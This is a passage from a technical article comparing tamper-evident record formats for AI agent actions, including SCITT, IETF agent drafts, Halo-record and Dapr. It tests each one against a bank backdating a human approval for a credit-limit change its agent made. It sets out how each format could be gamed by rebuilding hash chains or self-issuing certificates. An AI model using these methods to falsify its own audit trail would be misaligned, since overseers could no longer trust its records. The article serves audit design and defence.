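Agents also produce far more records. The Go database took more than six years to reach 50 million records, while a company whose agents complete 150,000 sessions a day would create as many in 11 months. Log readers need to keep up with that growth, and NVIDIA could not with Rekor v1. It was looking for signatures made in its name that didn't belong to any of its releases. The log couldn't be searched by that kind of identity, so NVIDIA had to read every entry, and its scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew.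 Rekor v2 uses static files, as the newer certificate logs do, which made the scan roughly 100 times faster, so a single program can keep up.

Sigstore only has to check whether a signature was made within a ten-minute period, so a clock that is a few seconds off rarely matters. It could matter in the bank's dispute, where two seconds separate the approval from the database update.

### What the bank could borrow

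Sigstore's short-lived certificates would suit approvals. Suppose the supervisor has to log in for each approval and gets a new certificate from an outside authority. Let s be the time when the certificate becomes valid and T the time when an independent timestamp authority stamps her signature. Let c be the time when she really signs, and d the date written in the approval. The signature existed by T, so c ≤ T. The verifier rejects any approval dated before the certificate, so d ≥ s. It also requires T to fall within the certificate's ten minutes. Together, these rules give

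c − d ≤ T − s ≤ 10 minutes.

If she approves the change at 16:30, her new certificate is valid only from about 16:29, so the verifier rejects the claimed time of 14:05:47. If she got a certificate at 14:05 and saved the key, the 16:30 timestamp falls after that certificate has expired. The bank could still misuse its own login system to impersonate her, but it would have to date the false approval close to when it was actually made.

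Go's rule of one hash for each module and version also carries over to agent sessions, with one final chain head for each session number. The bank would have to assign the numbers in advance, because otherwise it could log a second version of a session under a different number.

The go command's consistency check works for private records too, because it uses only hashes. The bank's customer app could save the log's latest checkpoint and compare it with the next one each time it opens. Thousands of customers' apps would then check automatically that no earlier entries had been changed or removed, without revealing anything about other customers. The check would be worth little unless someone other than the bank wrote the checking code.

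The bank should save each inclusion proof with the record it covers, as with Bitcoin proofs. Rekor v2 starts a new log about once a year and closes the old one. Sigstore advises users to keep the proof they receive when they upload an entry instead of asking for it later.

The monitoring that protects Go packages doesn't work for the bank's approvals, because outsiders can't tell from a hash that an approval is false. The bank's auditor therefore needs access to the entries themselves and must be required to compare a sample of them with the database's log and the supervisor's own list of approvals.

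## Proposed record formats for AI agents

An auditor who samples approvals at several companies needs records that one checking program can read. Since early 2026, several people have proposed common formats for agent records, most of which combine hash chains and signatures. The format also determines whose clock supplies the dates and whether the bank must send anything to an outsider, so it affects how easily the bank can backdate an approval.

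### The late-approval test

A single backdating attack is enough to compare the formats. Suppose the harness raised customer 4471's limit at 14:05:49 on 10 March without approval. On 13 March, a bank employee writes an approval and dates it 14:05:47 on 10 March, two seconds before the change.

The employee can add the approval to the end of the log as a new entry with an old date. The employee can also insert it before the database update, in which case the bank rebuilds and re-signs every later entry. The bank controls the harness and its signing keys but does not control any outside service.

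### Signed statements and receipts

SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust, extends the idea of Certificate Transparency to signed statements of any kind. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe it. The IETF published their document in June as RFC 9943, on its Standards Track. They wrote it for software supply chains, but a SCITT log doesn't need to understand what a statement contains, so the bank could use one for approvals:

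1. The bank, as the issuer, signs a statement such as "Supervisor approves €20,000 for customer 4471". The signed part also names the bank and a subject, for instance the session number.
2. The bank sends the statement to a transparency service, which checks the signature and the required fields.
3. The service applies its registration policy, the rules for what it accepts.
4. The service adds the statement to an append-only log.
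5. The service returns a receipt, which the bank stores with the statement.

A companion standard, RFC 9942, defines the receipt as a signed proof about the log. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt offline. The example receipt in RFC 9943 contains the log's size (eight), the statement's position and three hashes, much like the inclusion proof for one of the bank's eight sessions.

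The bank can register the same statement with several services and collect a receipt from each. If the text is too sensitive to send, the bank can sign a statement that contains only the text's hash. The statement's subject also helps expose duplicate versions, because an auditor with access to the log can collect everything registered under one session number and would notice two conflicting approvals.

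### What a receipt proves about time

Birkholz and colleagues define the registration time as when the service added the statement to its log. Their example receipt has no field for this time, although a service could include a signed time as an extra claim. Without that claim, the example receipt shows only that the statement was in the log when the log had eight entries. The verifier needs outside evidence of when that was, such as a witness's cosignature.

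A service can also issue a fresh receipt for an old statement, so a receipt may be dated later than the registration. Unless the policy guarantees it, verifiers can't assume that issuers signed the statements in the order the log lists them.

RFC 9943 requires services to verify signatures but leaves any rule about dates to each service's policy. A service without such a rule would register the late approval on 13 March and return a valid receipt. A verifier can at least find out which rules applied that day, because the service must register its policy in its own log and keep enough information for auditors to repeat the checks.

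An honest issuer can lose its early registration date if someone steals the key that the service uses to sign receipts. The service may roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts from there. Any genuine approval registered after that point would have to be registered again, with a later registration time. A second receipt from another service would preserve the original date.

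### Five designs and their status

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and a draft expires after six months unless a new version replaces it. The three agent formats below are individual drafts, not adopted standards:

- Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, applies SCITT to agents and gives the log to an independent custodian. The April version expired on 15 October, and no later one appears to have replaced it.
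- Sharif revised the Agent Audit Trail format on 19 August 2026. This version expires on 19 February 2027.
- Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, define a common format for whole conversations. The February version expired on 29 August.

Two other designs are available as software. One is Halo-record, an open-source Python package by Brian Kuan. The other is part of Dapr, an open-source system for running distributed applications. Dapr (2026) announced optional tamper detection in version 1.18, released in June.

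| Design | Who signs | Whose clock dates the event | Outside anchoring | Deadline for anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Execution profile | The operator signs the record, the custodian signs the receipt | The operator's | Required | Five minutes after capture |
| Agent Audit Trail | The agent or a separate recorder, if anyone | The recorder's | Optional | None |
| Verifiable conversations | Whoever produces the record | The recorder's | Optional | None |
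| Halo-record | Nobody | The operator's | Optional | None |
| Dapr 1.18 | The operator's own installation | The operator's | None described | None |

### An independent custodian

In Emirdag's profile, the bank signs one record for each "material action", such as a payment or a credit decision. It sends the record to a custodian that has no financial or operational interest in the agent. Each record contains a sequence number and the hash of the previous record.

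Let A be the time of the action, C the time when the bank's software captured it, and S the time when the bank submits the record. The custodian must reject the record unless

A ≤ C and S − C ≤ 300 seconds.

The bank supplies both A and C, and no rule limits the gap between them. On 13 March it can submit an approval with A set to 14:05:47 on 10 March and C set to one minute ago. The custodian will accept the approval, which will also pass the profile's later verification procedure, because that procedure checks the content hash, the chain, the signature and the sequence number but doesn't compare dates.

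The attack fails when a verifier reads the custodian's receipt, which shows an admission time of 13 March and a later sequence number than the database update's. Inserting the approval before the update fails outright because the custodian already holds the original chain.

The 300-second rule doesn't force the bank to submit records promptly either. The bank could hold a record for three days, rewrite it repeatedly, and enter a new capture time just before submitting it. A better rule would compare the action time with the custodian's admission time and mark any record that is more than, say, ten minutes late. Marking late records is better than rejecting them because honest banks have network failures. Under the current rule, a ten-minute failure would make some genuine records inadmissible unless the bank changed their capture times.

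The profile has no standard action type for a human approval. The bank can define its own, or the record of the credit decision can refer to an approval stored elsewhere. That reference is text and need not contain a hash. If the harness wrote "approval 881" on 10 March, the bank could create document 881 three days later, and the custodian's chain would still be intact. Putting the document's hash in the reference would prevent this.

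The record also has an optional field for the admission time. But the bank signs the record before admission, so filling in this field afterwards would change the content hash. Verifiers should take the admission time from the receipt instead.

The profile depends on the custodian being independent of the operator. Emirdag acknowledges that if the two collude, they can fabricate, suppress or modify evidence, and anyone who relies only on that custodian's receipts won't be able to detect it. Outside witnesses would make this harder, but the profile doesn't require them. Its receipts also don't yet follow RFC 9942, because they use a hash chain that the IETF has not registered for this purpose.

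### The Agent Audit Trail

Sharif's August revision adds a twelfth mandatory field, which records whether the recorder wrote an entry before, during or after the action. For high-risk systems, the recorder must log the authorisation decision before the agent takes any action that changes something outside itself, such as a database. Sharif added these rules because a log written after the fact can't show that a check happened before the action.

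However, the recorder fills in this field itself, so on 13 March the employee can label the approval "pre_execution". That breaks the format's rules, but a checking program can't detect this because it checks only that certain entries, such as refusals, have the required label.

If the bank appends the approval to the original session, the record fails the check that dates never decrease. The bank could pass the check by putting the approval in a new session dated 10 March, or by inserting it into the original session and rebuilding the hashes and any signatures.

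The revision adds an optional field for an RFC 3161 token and recommends it for the two highest of the format's five trust levels. But neither the procedure for verifying a chain nor the checklist for verification programs includes the token, and the draft doesn't define which bytes the timestamp authority should stamp. The bank could leave the token out of the rebuilt entries and still pass every required check.

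Two of the draft's other recommendations would have stopped the insertion if the bank had followed them on 10 March. One is to store a hash of the whole session in a separate append-only system, which has to be outside the bank's control. The other is to let someone other than the operator, such as an outside auditor, keep an append-only copy of the log and compare it with the original every hour or day.

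The format also hides honest delays. An entry's timestamp must be the time of the event, and no field shows when the recorder wrote the entry. If the supervisor did approve the change on 10 March but the harness recorded the approval on 13 March, the entry looks the same as one written on time.

### A conversation signed at the end

Coding agents from different vendors store their conversations in different formats. Birkholz and colleagues propose translating the conversations into one format and signing the whole record. Software that builds the record during a conversation must wait until the conversation ends or reaches a defined checkpoint before signing it.

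No hash chain links the entries, and their timestamps are optional, so on 13 March the bank can insert the approval anywhere in the conversation, sign the result and pass every check. The draft warns that attackers can backdate records and that only the signer vouches for the times. It recommends an outside timestamp or a transparency service when someone needs independent proof of time.

The signed package also has a summary with the session's start and end times. The signature doesn't cover this summary, so anyone can change those times without invalidating the signature. A verifier should use the times inside the record.

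The package can include SCITT receipts. If the bank had registered the conversation on the evening of 10 March, and the auditor required a receipt from that day, the altered version would fail because its hash would not match the registered one. One receipt per conversation also adds less overhead than one per action, but the exposure window then lasts as long as the conversation unless the bank also registers checkpoints.

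### Halo-record with and without a witness

Without a witness, the bank can insert the approval, rebuild the hashes and pass the package's "halo verify" command.

Halo-record's project page describes a demonstration in which users delete a line from a log and the report detects the deletion. The demonstration shows only that the package catches an edit by someone who doesn't rebuild the chain.

A witness makes the insertion detectable. Suppose a witness stored the number of entries, four, and the hash of the newest one on the evening of 10 March. The rebuilt chain has a different hash at entry four, which "halo anchor --check" should detect.

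An appended approval is harder to catch. If someone adds it as entry nine on 13 March, the first four entries still match the witness's copy. The project page describes checking the count and the hash but not the dates, so the approval would apparently pass. To catch it, the verifier has to notice that the entry is dated 10 March but was not among the four that existed that evening.

The example command on the project page writes the witness's data to a local file. If the bank keeps that file, it can rewrite both the file and the log.

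Halo-record can also import entries from existing logs. It labels each entry with its source but keeps imported and directly recorded entries in the same chain. An old date on a new entry may therefore be legitimate, and the verifier would need outside evidence of when the imported log was written. Few people have faced these problems yet. Kuan told Zorz in August that most users were engineers and security researchers trying the package out.

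### Signed histories in Dapr

Dapr runs a helper program called a sidecar next to each application. Its workflows save every step in a database so they can resume after a crash. Version 1.18 can run an agent's tool calls as workflows, so the saved steps can serve as part of the agent's record.

According to Dapr's *Workflow history signing*, the sidecar signs each new batch of events together with a hash of the previous signature. It stores the events, the signature and its certificate in the same database. Dapr checks the entire chain each time it loads a workflow. If a running workflow fails this check, Dapr keeps the altered history for investigators and stops the workflow, so the agent doesn't act on that history. The other four designs lack this protection. If a finished workflow fails the check, Dapr only returns an error to whoever reads it.

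A database administrator without the signing key can't insert the late approval, because the hash of the events would no longer match the signed one. Someone who steals a sidecar's key on 13 March faces another check. The certificate must have been valid at the time of the events, and one issued on 13 March was not valid on 10 March. But according to the documentation, this check uses only the last event in each batch, so a thief might get an old date past it by adding a current event to the same batch.

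The bank itself can backdate the approval and still pass all the checks. In a standard installation, the certificates come from Sentry, a certificate authority that the bank runs, so the bank can issue itself a certificate valid from 10 March, insert the approval and sign the whole history again. Dapr's documentation doesn't describe any outside timestamp or witness that would reveal this.

Sentry's root certificate expires after a year by default, and histories that depend on it can then no longer be verified. Dapr recommends renewing the certificate with the same private key, which keeps old histories verifiable but also preserves the key the bank would need to issue backdated certificates.

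Dapr makes no exception for old items, so it avoids one weakness of the old Windows driver rules. If a workflow began without signatures, Dapr won't add them later, so a signed history can't include earlier unsigned entries.

The feature is still a preview and is off by default. It requires mTLS, the encrypted connections for which Sentry issues certificates. Dapr's announcement says the sidecar won't start if signing is on but mTLS is off, while the documentation says signing is "silently disabled" in that case, so operators should check that the signatures exist.

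### Approvals registered before the action

Requiring an agent to wait for approval before it acts could make a late approval useless. *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026), another individual draft, published in July, proposes a signed record of the decision to allow, deny or challenge an action before the harness sends it out. The record is tied to the exact bytes of the request.

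If the bank's database accepted an update only with a receipt for a matching authorisation, the harness would have needed that receipt to change the limit on 10 March. An approval written on 13 March could not explain the change. The bank would have to build this check into the database, and someone outside the bank would have to run the log. Otherwise the bank could bypass the check and create both documents afterwards.

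Other drafts assign trust differently. One on the IETF's document tracker treats the registry that stores agent records as "NOT a trusted party" and has independent witnesses countersign its checkpoints. *Agent Action Receipts* (2026) names at least five competing drafts and states that chaining, signing and checking such records offline are not new. With so many overlapping proposals, a bank that adopts one now should make sure it can export its records to another format, along with the original bytes, hashes and tokens.

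### Why anchoring is usually optional

One reason is delay. Sharif estimates that hashing and signing an entry takes about 2 milliseconds, while getting an outside timestamp takes 50 to 200. For an agent that writes 10,000 entries a day, stamping each one would add between 8 and 33 minutes of waiting. That is a good reason not to stamp every entry, but a weak reason to omit timestamps altogether, since stamping the chain head once an hour would take less than five seconds a day.

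Some agents also work without an internet connection. Halo-record makes no network calls unless the user turns on the witness, so it can run on an isolated network. A format that required an immediate receipt would exclude these agents. They can still send their chain head when they reconnect, but the exposure window then includes all the time they were offline.

Confidentiality is harder to protect. Even when Emirdag's custodian doesn't receive a record's contents, it receives the agent's identifier, the time of each action and a sequence number, which together reveal how busy the agent is. Halo-record's witness learns the number of entries. An operator reveals less by sending one hash at fixed times, whether or not the agent has done anything.

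For credit decisions, the AI Agent Execution profile requires the bank to remove at least one sensitive value from the record and keep its hash. The hash has no nonce, so someone with the record could recover a short value, such as a customer number, by hashing guesses until one matches.

These are fair reasons for a format to leave anchoring optional. The bank's customers or its auditor can still require it by putting an anchoring schedule in a contract before the agent starts work. A schedule written only in the log's first entry would not be enough, because the bank could rewrite that entry too.
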